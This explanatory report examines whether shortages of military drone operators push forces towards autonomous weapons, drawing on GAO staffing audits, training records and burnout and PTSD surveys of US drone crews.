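# Do shortages of remote operators push humans out of the loop?

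## Why unmanned machines need so many people

A drone is an aircraft with no crew on board. People control it from a ground station, which may be on another continent, and boats, ground robots and driverless cars are now controlled in the same way. A remote operator is anyone who flies, drives, supervises or assists such a machine from a distance. Good operators are often scarce. One argument is that an organisation short of operators gradually gives its machines more of the work, and later more of the decisions, including in the worst case the decision to kill.

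Unmanned aircraft still need people to operate them. "There is really nothing 'unmanned' about RPAs," Major General John Shanahan, then head of the Air Force's intelligence agency, said in a National Guard article. RPA stands for remotely piloted aircraft, the US Air Force's name for large drones such as the Predator, which it retired in 2018, and the Reaper. Each has a crew of two on the ground. The pilot flies the aircraft, and the sensor operator works its cameras and other sensors. Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities* describes the airmen from more than 30 career fields who support them, including maintainers, intelligence analysts, mission planners and weather forecasters, who are needed because these aircraft cope worse with bad weather than a fighter or an airliner does.

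### One combat line

The Air Force measures its drone operations in combat lines, which some documents call combat air patrols. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines a combat line as the capacity to keep an RPA over a region almost continuously, 24 hours a day, counting the flight there and back. One line takes about four aircraft, three in the theatre of war and one at home for training.

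A drone mission also takes two crews. A small team overseas launches the drone and, after it climbs, passes control by satellite link to a crew in the United States, which flies the mission. The overseas team then takes back control to land the drone. U.S. Air Force maintainers attend the handover to make sure the link holds.

Shifts further multiply the number of people needed. A drone can stay up while a fresh crew takes over, whereas a crewed aircraft has to come home when its pilot tires or its fuel runs out. For that reason, a drone "demands more manning than a manned aircraft per sortie", according to a reservist who was about to retrain on the Predator. Air & Space Forces Magazine took the quote from a report by Janae Daniels for the Arnold Engineering Development Center, an Air Force test site.

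In March 2016 General Hawk Carlisle, the head of Air Combat Command, told the Senate that crews worked ten-hour days, flew for six days, did other duties on the seventh and then had two days off, according to Stanley in *COMACC addresses RPA health to Senate Armed Services Committee*. If briefings and handovers leave eight of the ten hours for flying, three pilots can cover one day. But each pilot flies on only six days out of nine, so a squadron needs roughly 3 × 9/6, or 4.5, pilots to keep one seat filled around the clock, without allowing for illness, leave or courses.

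The official figure is about twice as high. In its 2014 audit of the Air Force's drone pilots, GAO reported a ratio of ten pilots for each line. A study by the service's own manpower agency had recommended nine, but the service kept ten. GAO thought the study had left out some of the flying and administrative work. The Air Force put its total need for the 65 lines ordered by the Secretary of Defense at 1,600 to 1,650 pilots, or about 25 per line. That total includes commanders, staff posts and training as well as the squadrons.

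Pilots are still a small part of the whole. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists the people behind one 24-hour patrol, and added up by role they come to 212:

| Role | People |
|---|---|
| Maintenance | 77 |
| Leadership | 39 |
| Full-motion video crew | 30 |
| Weapons and tactics | 16 |
| Pilots | 14 |
| Sensor operators | 14 |
| Signals intelligence | 12 |
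| Mission coordinators | 10 |

Other totals are lower. The U.S. Air Force has given a figure of nearly 200, and Carlisle's "almost 8,000 airmen" for 60 lines works out to about 130 per line. The totals probably differ because the sources count different jobs. In the Guardian's count, fewer than one in seven people are pilots or sensor operators, so even software that flew the aircraft perfectly would leave most of the jobs in the table unchanged.

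Commanders have nonetheless concentrated on the flying crews. In *Air Force Wants to Decrease Manning for Its UAVs*, Pawlyk (2018) quoted Steven Kwast, the general in charge of Air Force training, who compared about ten people per drone with 1.5 per crewed aircraft. The comparison is a little unfair because a drone stays up around the clock, while a fighter flies for a few hours. Kwast concluded that the service had to wean itself from "this massive manpower-intensive architecture", perhaps with artificial intelligence.

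### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons sort them by the human's position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can step in before the machine acts. *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), matches these terms to the Pentagon's, which calls a weapon with a human on the loop "human-supervised". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* adds that a human in the loop corresponds roughly to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" class.

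The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as a weapon with an operator on the loop, able to run a whole mission while a person supervises. In practice, Just Security reports, the operator must still make the final call to engage or abort, which puts a human back in the loop. The difference comes from policy, since the hardware is the same. The usual example of a weapon with humans out of the loop is Israel's Harpy, which has been able to find and attack enemy radars on its own since the early 1990s.

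The labels are ambiguous unless someone specifies which loop they describe. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of a radar-guided air-to-air missile. A pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and fires, and the missile then guides itself to the target. A human is in the loop if the loop means the decision to launch, but not if it means the missile's guidance.

In supervisory control, a person sets goals and handles exceptions while automation does the moment-to-moment control. An operator might enter a route and an altitude, then take over only if an engine overheats. This makes one-to-many control possible, in which one operator supervises several machines at once, since nobody can fly five aircraft by hand. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) describes a civil test of this arrangement in simulated air traffic around San Francisco Bay.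 *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a military example, in which the Ukrainian unit Lasar's Group assigns a raid by five bomber drones to one pilot to save manpower.

Meaningful human control is a standard for judging such arrangements. Definitions vary, but they share the idea that people must have enough information, time and power to decide on a use of force. An operator who has watched a building for an hour, knows who is inside and can refuse the strike meets the standard under any definition. Someone who clears forty requests in an hour, each with one blurred image, is formally in the loop but probably fails it. Campaigners at Human Rights Watch and IHRC reflect this gap in their term "fully autonomous weapons", which covers even some systems that technically have a human on the loop. US policy avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". The Department of Defense's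 *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a wording that American diplomats have described as deliberately flexible.

### Automating flight and automating force

The crew in a drone's ground station keeps the aircraft flying and in the right place, and decides whether to attack, and whom. Software can take over either job without the other, and much confusion about "autonomy" comes from treating them as one.

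A weapon is autonomous, in the usual legal sense, if it can select and engage targets without human intervention. *Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law, calls selecting and engaging targets the critical functions, and finds that the Pentagon and the Red Cross use the same test in slightly different words. A surveillance drone can do all of its own flying, including take-off, landing, navigation and holding an orbit, without taking any decision about force away from a person. The Pentagon's directive accordingly excludes unarmed platforms, "whether autonomous or semi-autonomous".

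Conversely, a pilot could fly every metre of a mission by hand and still strike a target that software had chosen. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which merges sensor feeds and picks targets should count as part of an autonomous weapon.

The line between steering a drone and choosing its target is sometimes unclear. Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a drone to a chosen target over the last stretch of flight, when the radio link may be lost. If the operator picked the target, this looks like automated flight. But in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens and, according to Just Security, the drones' own computer vision could also identify and prioritise targets.

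A shortage of pilots is, on its face, a reason to automate flight, and a squadron can do that without changing who decides to fire. The worry is that once a crew no longer has to fly by hand, commanders may fill its spare time with more aircraft, and each armed aircraft brings its own decisions about force.

### The claim as a chain

Set out in full, the argument that shortages push people out of the loop has four links.

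1. *Demand outgrows trained people.* The Air Force flew 12 combat lines in 2006 and 60 ten years later. Small drones have since repeated the pattern on a larger scale, and Halldale Group's *US Army Drone Supply Outpaces Its Trained Operators* describes an army that has the machines before it has the people. To establish this link one would want counts of posts and of the people who fill them, over several years, and a gap that persists after the service has raised pay and widened recruitment. A single bad year would not do.

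2. *Each person gets more machines.* This is a choice, and organisations have others. In 2015 and 2016 the Air Force went the opposite way: it cut its daily lines from 65 to 60 and sent the pilots it freed to the training school. A study by IDA, the Institute for Defense Analyses, found another way out for the larger drones. If a service splits a mission into launch, transit, surveillance and weapons use, civilians can do some of the parts. Good evidence here would be a document or an order that names the shortage as the reason, together with a ratio of machines to people that really rises in service.

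3. *Attention per decision falls.* The arithmetic is simple. If an operator has *m* machines and each brings *d* decisions an hour, there are at most 60/(*m* × *d*) minutes for each decision. One machine with two decisions an hour allows thirty minutes; five such machines allow six. The fall is not inevitable, though, because good automation lowers *d*, and six undisturbed minutes may be plenty. Only measurement can settle it: experiments that record how quickly people respond, how much they notice and what they miss as the number of machines goes up.

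4. *Approval becomes a formality, or the organisation drops it.* In the first case the operator still presses the button but would have pressed it whatever the screen showed. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking automation bias. Refusal rates and seconds per approval would be evidence of it, and better still would be tests that slip wrong proposals in among the right ones. In the second case one would look for a change of rules, from a human in the loop to a human on it. The Altius is a reminder that rules can also hold out against what the machine is able to do.

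Evidence for one link does not establish the next. A force can be badly short of pilots and still assign a full crew to every strike, and an operator in a fully staffed office can approve proposals without properly checking them.

### Three rival views

Some who accept that autonomy is spreading think staffing has little to do with it. Jamming cuts the radio link between drone and pilot, so the drone must finish the job alone or fail, however many pilots are available. Just Security gives the example of Russia's V2U, a munition built to keep working where radio control is impossible. Speed is another reason for autonomy, because an incoming swarm may leave less time than a person needs to react. A third is cost. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the mission of a planned US command for drones and robots, which includes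 "cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange". Cost is the hardest of these motives to separate from staffing, since Kwast's complaint about the ten people per drone was that they were "too expensive".

A second view is that autonomy saves few people and mostly moves the work, which military writers have called the autonomy paradox. The Air Force capped its fleet at 65 patrols in part because budgets were tight and sensors were collecting data at rates that "vastly exceed what our analysts can fully exploit", as Secretary Michael Donley put it in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Balancing Act*. According to the magazine's *Apples and Oranges*, a patrol by the larger Global Hawk took about 260 people, some 160 of them imagery analysts, against about 170 for a Predator or Reaper patrol. The Air Force spokesman who supplied the numbers warned that the aircraft do different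 jobs, so the comparison cannot show that automation raises staffing, but it does show that replacing pilots may not be the way to reduce it. If this view is right, the shortage never goes away and the second link brings no relief.

The third view is that automation could improve human oversight. Tired people oversee badly, and one sensor operator quoted by the National Guard had at one point flown eight hours a day for nearly three months. Automation that takes over routine work could leave such a person with more attention for the decision to fire. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports a version of this view from Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, speaking about uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed ones. Cropsey described a "massive cognitive load" that already overwhelms operators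 and said that the service is failing them unless it applies technology to the problem. The hope is reasonable, but it depends on commanders letting operators use the time saved to examine each target more closely. If commanders assign them another aircraft instead, the third link applies again.

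## Staffing audits of military drone crews

The best evidence that demand for drone crews outgrew supply comes from five GAO audits of the American military's drone workforce between 2014 and 2020, beginning with *Air Force* (2014). Each audit answered a different request from Congress.

| Audit | What GAO examined | What GAO recommended |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2014 | Numbers, working conditions and promotion of Air Force drone pilots | Recalculate how many pilots a combat line needs, and set a minimum; plan recruitment and retention; consider enlisted or civilian pilots |
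| GAO, 2015 | Training of Army and Air Force drone pilots | Include drone pilots' readiness in Army status reports; reduce the risk from inexperienced instructors |
| GAO, 2017 | Workforce planning in both services | Fit the plans to the causes of the shortfalls; study the use of civilians; compare costs |
| GAO, 2019 | Promotion of drone crews, and the staff posts open to them | Review how the Air Force manages staff posts reserved for aviators |
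| GAO, 2020 | Numbers of pilots, sensor operators and instructors; quality of life | Track progress towards full staffing; recount the instructors the school needs |

The Air Force added drone pilots quickly, going from about 400 in 2008 to 1,366 in December 2013, but it still had only 85% of the roughly 1,600 it needed. By March 2015 that share had slipped to 83%.

### A moving target

GAO works with three numbers. Requirements are the posts that the Air Force judges essential for its approved missions. Authorised posts are the ones that Congress funds, and assigned personnel are the people who fill them. In its 2020 audit GAO compared authorised posts with assigned people for the crews of the Predator and the Reaper:

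| | Authorised posts | People assigned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots, August 2015 | 1,168 | 908 | 22% |
| Pilots, September 2019 | 1,652 | 1,320 | 20% |
| Sensor operators, September 2019 | 1,277 | 919 | 28% |

The pilot force grew by about 45% in four years. Authorised posts grew by 41%, so the share that were vacant barely changed, and the shortfall rose from 260 to 332 pilots. The number of posts required grew faster, by about 74% over fiscal years 2015 to 2019. If that figure covers the same pilots, the share of required posts that were filled fell by about a sixth.

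According to GAO, requirements rose every year because the Air Force planned a new drone wing, a formation of several squadrons, so that crews could take turns out of combat. The service had meanwhile cut the number of patrols it flew. Much of the 2019 shortage therefore seems to have come from the plan to give crews rest, rather than from commanders asking for more aircraft, which is the usual explanation.

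The number of drone pilots the Air Force said it needed rose by about 50%, from 1,600 in December 2013 to 2,404 in fiscal year 2018. The 2019 audit reports a 76% increase between fiscal years 2013 and 2018, but its starting figure of 1,366 is the number of pilots the Air Force actually had in December 2013, according to both the 2014 and 2020 audits.

By 2019, the Air Force was shorter of sensor operators than of pilots, although the public debate was mostly about pilots. The sensor operator shortage had been under 10% in fiscal 2016. The Air Force missed its target for new sensor operators every year from 2015 to 2019, partly because about 11% of candidates failed a screening during basic training. Contractors were also offering experienced sensor operators more than $100,000 a year, according to an Air Force document. Each crew needs one pilot and one sensor operator, so having only 919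 sensor operators limits how many of the 1,320 pilots can be used, and software that automates the flying doesn't reduce the sensor operator shortage.

### Flying short-handed

Squadrons covered the gap by having each pilot fly more. GAO found between 7 and 8.5 pilots for each combat line, compared with the official ten, and officials recalled times when the ratio had dropped to 6. With seven pilots per line, each pilot flies 43% more than with ten. The Air Force warns in its own rules that combat capability and flight safety suffer when the ratio is too low, but in 2014 it had not set a minimum, so it had no agreed point at which to turn down a patrol.

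Regional commanders request drone patrols, and the Joint Staff at the Pentagon settles disputes between them and the services. Air Force officials told GAO that they had refused requests that would have pushed the crew ratio too low, but that the Joint Staff had overridden some of the refusals. The commanders did not have to find crews for the patrols they requested, which helps to explain why a well-known shortage lasted so long.

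Before 2014 the service had lengthened pilots' tours on drones, then extended them indefinitely. It had also mobilised reservists, put off opening an advanced weapons school and pulled instructors out of the classroom to fly. These measures required more hours from each person without assigning anyone more aircraft, and the normal crew remained two people for one drone.

Training suffered most. In fiscal 2013, one unit logged about 19,600 hours of combat flying and about 940 of training. For its 2015 audit, GAO examined the records of seven units at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, whose pilots were supposed to stay trained for seven kinds of mission. On average, only 35% of the pilots had completed the training for every kind. At least 91% had completed it for reconnaissance, which they flew every day, but only 26% had for air interdiction, which means destroying or diverting enemy forces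 before they can be used. The head of Air Combat Command wrote in December 2014 that drone units had done "virtually no continuation training" since 2007.

GAO acknowledged that seven units are too few to represent the whole service, but the pattern makes sense. It also suggests that a shortage could weaken human judgement even without automation. The crew may be complete and a person may make every decision, but that person has had little practice in the less common missions, some of which involve using weapons.

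### The training bottleneck

The shortage of drone crews made it harder to train new ones. Most active-duty crews learn to fly the Reaper at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico. In March 2015, its drone training squadrons had 63% of their planned staff because the Air Force needed the instructors in combat units. The head of Air Combat Command wrote that "pilot production has been decimated." A headquarters official told GAO that the lack of instructors was a key reason for the lack of pilots elsewhere.

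That year the Air Force adopted a "Get Well Plan" to fill every instructor post at the school and every combat pilot post. The plan nearly succeeded at the school, which had filled 137 of 147 pilot instructor posts in March 2017 and 128 of 141 sensor operator instructor posts a few months earlier. GAO found that by September 2019 the numbers had fallen to 110 pilot instructors and 82 sensor operator instructors.

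Even with every instructor post filled, the school's active-duty instructors could have taught only 47% of the course. The Air Force had set the number of posts in 2009 for a course of 49 training days and had not updated it by July 2019, by which time the course had grown to 83 days. In practice, active-duty instructors taught 27% of the course and contractors taught 53%. The remaining 20% did not take place.

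Those figures are roughly consistent. Two thirds of the posts were filled, and two thirds of 47% is 31%, a little above what the active-duty staff managed. Inexperience may explain the difference. Of 25 new instructors due for the session that began in August 2019, 17 had never been an instructor or evaluator in a squadron, and each had to finish more training before teaching certain classes.

In June 2019 the general in charge of this training suspended about 15% of the syllabus until October 2020 at the earliest. The shorter course got more students through with the same staff, but it left squadrons, whose own members are short of time, to give new arrivals further training. A training official told GAO that when crews leave the service, fewer people remain to fly or teach, so the remaining instructors work harder and some of them leave too.

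### A choice of priorities?

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about autonomous weapons, thinks the shortage resulted from a choice of priorities. In his view, the Air Force could have had enough drone pilots if it had wanted them as much as it wanted other things.

GAO's findings give this view considerable support. The first stage of training cost about $65,000 per drone pilot in 2014, compared with an average of $557,000 for the matching stage for pilots of crewed aircraft. In fiscal 2013 the Air Force recruited 110 new drone pilots against a goal of 179, but it did not offer a recruiting bonus because officials wanted to try all the free options first. Headquarters staff agreed that the official crew ratio was probably too low and said that updating it had not been a top priority.

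The Air Force also contributed to its shortage of drone pilots by limiting the job to officers, while the Army and the Marine Corps let enlisted soldiers and marines fly drones. The Air Force wanted more qualified people in charge because drones fly in complex airspace and sometimes fire missiles, but GAO found that it had never formally tested whether enlisted or civilian pilots would do worse.

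But the Air Force had few spare pilots to move. According to GAO's *Military Personnel* (2018), it had 27% fewer fighter pilots than authorised posts in fiscal 2017, a larger shortfall than for drone pilots. It had already lent the drone squadrons many pilots who normally flew crewed aircraft. In March 2016 they filled 37% of drone pilot posts, and headquarters staff told GAO that no other career field relied on temporary pilots as much. Scharre's point holds better for recruitment, pay and rank, where the Air Force was slow to use the options it had, than for the supply of experienced pilots.

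### The first remedies were about people

From 2015 the Air Force responded in several ways. The reduction in combat lines eased the workload. In November 2015 the Chief of Staff changed ten pilots per line from a target to a minimum, and in December the service began to train enlisted pilots, though only for the unarmed Global Hawk. It also moved some work to the Air National Guard and contractors.

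The Air Force also raised pay. In January 2015 it more than doubled a monthly payment, to $1,500, for drone pilots reaching the end of their six-year commitment. Retention bonuses later rose to $35,000 a year. These worked better on pilots who had previously flown crewed aircraft. The share of them accepting the bonus rose from 55% in fiscal 2016 to 75% in 2019, while the share among pilots who had only flown drones rose from 47% to 63% and then fell to 53%. A pilot can stay without taking the bonus, so these shares probably understate retention.

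Sensor operators received extra pay from November 2017 and a re-enlistment bonus the next year. In fiscal 2017, 35 of the 84 sensor operators finishing a first term re-enlisted (42%). In fiscal 2019, through May, 77 of 120 did (64%). The timing suggests the money helped, although senior sensor operators told GAO the sums were too small to affect their decisions.

Other measures were meant to improve the job. Air Combat Command gathered nearly 2,500 suggestions and turned them into more than 140 initiatives, including operations at another base, a medal for drone crews and permission to log combat time. The largest promise was "dwell", a planned period away from combat for rest and training. The Chief of Staff approved it in January 2017, to take full effect in fiscal 2024, and the new wing was to supply the crews. By the time of the 2020 audit, Air Combat Command had marked the wing as "complete"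 because it had passed the task to another office, but headquarters officials confirmed that the wing did not exist.

These remedies all involve adding crew members or improving their conditions, with better pay, fewer patrols and some time off. This seems to count against the claim that shortages push militaries towards automation. The Air Force had a severe and well-documented shortage for a decade, and it responded first by working its crews harder, then by paying them more and reducing their workload.

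This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because GAO's auditors were examining personnel management. They judged the Air Force against standards for recruiting, training and keeping staff, and almost all their recommendations were about those things. An Air Force office designing software to let one pilot fly several aircraft would be very unlikely to appear in such an audit. A service can also raise a bonus within a year, while a new control station takes much longer, so the service may try staffing measures first simply because they are quicker.

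GAO counted how many posts were empty and for how long, but its figures don't establish whether the shortage led anyone to choose automation. Answering that would require documents giving the reason, or a comparison with a similar force that had enough crews and automated anyway. The figures also cover only American crews. A country that flies fewer patrols, or lets enlisted people fly them, may never have had a similar shortage.

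### The gap closes

On paper, the shortage of drone pilots was over by 2022. The Air Force told GAO that the career field had been above 100% of its authorised strength since that year, and in May 2024 it stood at 115%. Officials credited high retention. By then, drone pilots were accepting retention bonuses at a higher rate than pilots of crewed aircraft.

A rise from 80% to over 100% in about three years is fast for a force that needs roughly a year to train each crew. The later percentages may cover a wider group than the Predator and Reaper pilots in the 2020 audit. The rise could also reflect cuts in Air Force posts as well as pilots staying, and GAO did not publish the underlying counts. Demand for new crews appears to have fallen. The Air Force finished a study of the school's instructor needs in 2021 but did not act on it. Officials told GAO in 2024 that this was because changes in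 the number of crews to train had left the school with enough instructors.

The Air Force has also begun giving crews the breaks it promised. In April 2024, Air Force Special Operations Command introduced a cycle of six months in combat and a year out. Air Combat Command, which has most of the crews, planned to start a cycle of six months on and six off in October 2025. Nuzzi describes a settled career field with two wings of its own in *18X hits major milestone*, an Air Force article about the first people to reach the top pilot rating by flying only drones. A squadron commander quoted in the article said that airmen "now have time to rest". A training squadron was also returning to combat operations, which would fit a lower demand for new crews.

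This reversal provides a rough test of whether a lack of Reaper pilots was the main reason for the Air Force's interest in automation. If it was, that interest should have declined after 2022, but it has not. Nuzzi mentions a recent switch to automatic take-off and landing by satellite link, and the service is still developing uncrewed jets to accompany its fighters. Either the Air Force has other reasons to automate, or it is still following plans it made during the shortage.

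### The Army's small drones

The Army's problem has been a lack of training more than a lack of pilots. GAO's 2015 audit drew on an Army review of units that flew the Shadow, a small reconnaissance drone. Of 65 units that were not on deployment, 61 were in the bottom two of four grades for training. They had averaged 150 flying hours, while the second-highest grade required 340. Of 13 units on deployment, 11 were in the top grade. At home, pilots often had other work. In all eight of GAO's focus groups with Army drone pilots, they said that duties such as mowing lawns, cleaning and standing guard took up a significant amount of their time.

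The Army was also short of good instructors, and it relaxed the entry requirements for its instructor course. Between October 2012 and February 2015, it waived at least one requirement, such as rank or flying hours, for 73 of the 186 pilots who took the course. It stopped waiving the proficiency requirements in fiscal 2015 but could still waive those on experience. Little had changed by GAO's next audit, which found that 61 of 73 units had flown less than half of the 340-hour goal. An Army review had also found that the service's drones had a higher mishap rate than its other aircraft, and officials said poor training had contributed.

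Small attack drones have brought the same difficulty to ordinary infantry. *No drones for Army squads, teams, 25th Infantry Division leader says* (Seck, 2025) reported in October 2025 that the Army was finding a limit to how many unmanned systems a unit could handle. But the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme set a deadline of fiscal 2026 for equipping every squad. By late September 2026 the Army had enough one-way attack drones to do so, and units had accepted 12,080 from the first round of purchases. The Army lacked soldiers trained to fly them, according to Colonel Gregory Merkl, who directs the programme for the Army. Halldale Group reports that he thinks coping with jammed signals should become as routine for a soldier as reading a map.

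Having more drones than operators is not alarming in itself, because one-way drones are more like ammunition than aircraft, and no army has one soldier per shell. The shortage is in hours of practice, which are spread over a very large number of people for whom flying is only part of the job. The Army is also training specialists, but on a small scale so far. Nieberg (2026), in *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school*, counted about 30 soldiers on the course in Arizona.

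In *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026), the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz cited reports that American units had done poorly against Ukrainian drone units in an exercise in Germany, and news that the Army would phase out a specialised drone unit. Bonuses and an extra wing would do little for an army in this position, since it already has the soldiers. It can give them more time to practise or buy drones that need less skill to fly.

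## Surveys of burnout and fatigue among drone crews

The Air Force kept its patrols flying through the shortage by having each crew work more hours. The effects were already apparent in 2006, when military researchers found more fatigue and burnout among Predator crews than among crews of conventional aircraft that were also in heavy demand. Naval Postgraduate School investigators surveyed Predator crews again that December and found the results "essentially unchanged", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Sleep, Perchance To Dream*.

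### Burnout and trauma

Burnout is a reaction to work that stays too demanding for too long. It is not a psychiatric diagnosis. The usual test is the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a questionnaire with three scales: emotional exhaustion (feeling drained by the job), cynicism (growing indifference to it) and professional efficacy (the sense of doing it well). High scores on the first two scales indicate burnout, as do low scores on the third. Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas (2011), in *Facets of Occupational Burnout*, used a version with 16 questions. They counted exhaustion or cynicism as high at 20 points or more out of 30, and efficacy as low at 12 or fewer out of 36.

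Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) starts with an event, such as suffering a serious injury or witnessing someone else's injury or death. For more than a month, the person relives the event, avoids reminders of it and stays on edge. The Air Force screened for PTSD with a checklist of 17 symptoms, each scored from 1 to 5, and treated a total of 50 or more as high risk. It measured general distress with a 45-item questionnaire about the past week, scored from 0 to 180, with 63 as the threshold.

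Widespread PTSD would suggest that what crews see and do is harming them, in which case hiring would mostly spread the harm across more people. Burnout suggests long hours and understaffing more than PTSD does, although killing people could also leave someone exhausted and cynical. Neither questionnaire is designed to detect moral injury, the distress of having done or witnessed something one believes to be wrong.

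### What the Air Force found

Ouma and colleagues surveyed 426 pilots and sensor operators from 12 squadrons. Wayne Chappelle, a psychologist at the Air Force's School of Aerospace Medicine, led two larger surveys, in 2010 and 2012, that included mission intelligence coordinators, who pass intelligence to the crew. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) compares the results of the two surveys. A companion article, *Assessment of occupational burnout in United States Air Force Predator/Reaper "drone" operators*, reports the 2012 burnout scores. A dash marks a figure missing from these reports.

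| Survey | People | Response rate | High exhaustion | High distress | High PTSD symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouma, active duty | 296 | – | 26% | – | – |
| Ouma, Guard and Reserve | 130 | – | 14% | – | – |
| Chappelle, 2010 | 670 | 39% | – | 20% | 5% |
| Chappelle, 2012 | 1,094 | 49% | 20% | 11% | 1.6% |

In 2012, about twelve times as many crew members had high exhaustion as high PTSD symptoms. Only 3% had low professional efficacy, so most of the exhausted members still thought they did the job well. The 2010 PTSD rate was above the 2% among airmen at the same base without a combat role, but well below the 12 to 17% that other researchers had estimated for soldiers back from Iraq and Afghanistan.

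High distress fell by almost half in two years. Chappelle and colleagues thought this might be partly because the Air Force had assigned psychologists to some units and made shifts more predictable. But the researchers had also switched from paper forms, handed out in group meetings, to an online survey. Over the same period, the share of respondents on evening or night shifts rose from 43% to 82%, and the share working more than 50 hours a week rose from 35% to 39%. If distress depended only on hours and shifts, it should have risen. Either the extra support helped a great deal or the two surveys reached different kinds of people.

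All of these figures come from volunteers' self-reports, usually requested by their commanders. At least half of the crews did not answer Chappelle's surveys. The most exhausted may have been too busy to reply or the most eager to complain, so the surveys could understate or overstate exhaustion. The surveys were anonymous, but respondents could still worry about their security clearances and promotions. Ouma and colleagues cited earlier work in which crew members in serious distress were very unlikely to seek care because they feared for their careers.

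Hardison, Aharoni and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, held 28 in-person focus groups with 186 airmen for *Stress and Dissatisfaction in the Air Force’s Remotely Piloted Aircraft Community* (2017), and found signs of burnout in about a third of them. Before any discussion, the researchers asked participants to write down what they liked and disliked about the job, so that they could not copy one another's complaints. Many also liked parts of the job, including the important missions, close colleagues and the chance to live near their families.

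### Killing or the work schedule?

Chappelle's surveys asked people to name their three main sources of stress at work and rate each from 0 to 10. Three researchers then grouped the answers that scored 8 or more. In both 2010 and 2012, these included too few colleagues, long hours and rotating shifts. People described six-day weeks, leave cancelled to keep patrols going and 12-hour shifts four days in a row. In 2010 they also named the strain of going from combat to family life every day, and in 2012, administrative work. No one listed combat as a top source of stress.

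The 2012 scores fit those answers. People who worked more than 50 hours a week were about twice as likely to report high distress, as were those on evening or night shifts and those who had done the job for over two years. These estimates are imprecise. For long hours, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.09 to 2.42, so the true effect could be small. People who worked long hours also had roughly four times the risk of high PTSD symptoms, but only 17 people had such symptoms. Chappelle and colleagues pointed out that people who work longer also see more violence on screen, so the effects of hours and trauma are hard to separate.

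Active-duty crews in Ouma's survey flew the same aircraft as Guard and Reserve crews, but high exhaustion was nearly twice as common among them. Shift work probably does not explain the difference, since just over half of each group attributed a moderate or large part of their stress to it. Longer hours might, as 57% of active-duty crews reported working 51 hours or more a week, compared with 20% of Guard and Reserve crews. The active-duty figures for hours add up to 109%, and the true share may be nearer 48%, which still leaves a wide gap. But Guard and Reserve crews were also older, and active-duty crews had more worries about promotion, remote bases and postings they had not chosen. The gap in average exhaustion scores was 0.42 standard deviations, below the 0.5 that Ouma and colleagues required to call a difference operationally relevant.

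According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, 48% of sensor operators on the unarmed Global Hawk reported high stress in Air Force surveys from 2009 to 2011, compared with 41% of those on the armed Predator and Reaper. Global Hawk crews never fire missiles, so that cannot be the cause of their stress, though they may still watch distressing scenes.

Recent evidence from China also points to work schedules. Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational health, risk factors, and protection among unmanned aerial vehicle operator*, surveyed 62 military drone operators in one high-altitude unit. About 40% reported insomnia and 45% memory problems. The researchers ranked workplace hazards by how common they were, how much worse the symptoms of exposed operators were, and how many body systems they affected. Badly organised work schedules ranked first with a score of 0.725, just above thin air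 at 0.717. The questionnaire covered hazards such as noise, workload and chemicals, but not watching or causing deaths, so the study can't show whether schedules matter more than killing.

There is also good evidence that killing affects crews. In 2019 GAO held 14 focus groups with 105 Reaper pilots and sensor operators at three bases, and participants in 13 of them said witnessing or causing violence did psychological harm. In ten groups, participants said some crew members had not understood at first what the job involved, including killing. One participant said fighter jets drop their bombs and leave, while Reaper crews may watch a target for 20 hours and then have to examine the bodies. About 74% of the drone pilots interviewed by Joseph Campo, an Air Force officer, recalled an emotional reaction to their first airstrike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Previous combat experience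 made little difference.

Seth Norrholm, a psychiatry researcher at Wayne State University, thinks drone crews can become closer to their targets than other aircrew do. In Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026), he described crews who follow a person for weeks or years, see him play football and eat with his family, and then receive the order to kill him. A literature review that Norrholm led in 2023 found that drone crews generally had more psychiatric symptoms than crews of conventional military aircraft.

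Another review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), reports more guilt and moral distress among crews who carry out strikes than among those who only watch. It describes part of this evidence as preliminary and adds that rates of diagnosed PTSD may be no different. It also argues that the standard definition of PTSD, which centres on threats to life, fits remote killing poorly. If so, a low PTSD rate could hide real psychological harm.

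Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-traumatic stress disorder among U.S. Army drone operators*, found that enlisted drone operators had a 34% lower risk of a PTSD diagnosis than other soldiers, after adjusting for differences between the groups. But the operators were also 35% less likely to be screened, and those who were screened scored about the same as other screened soldiers, so the army may have missed some cases.

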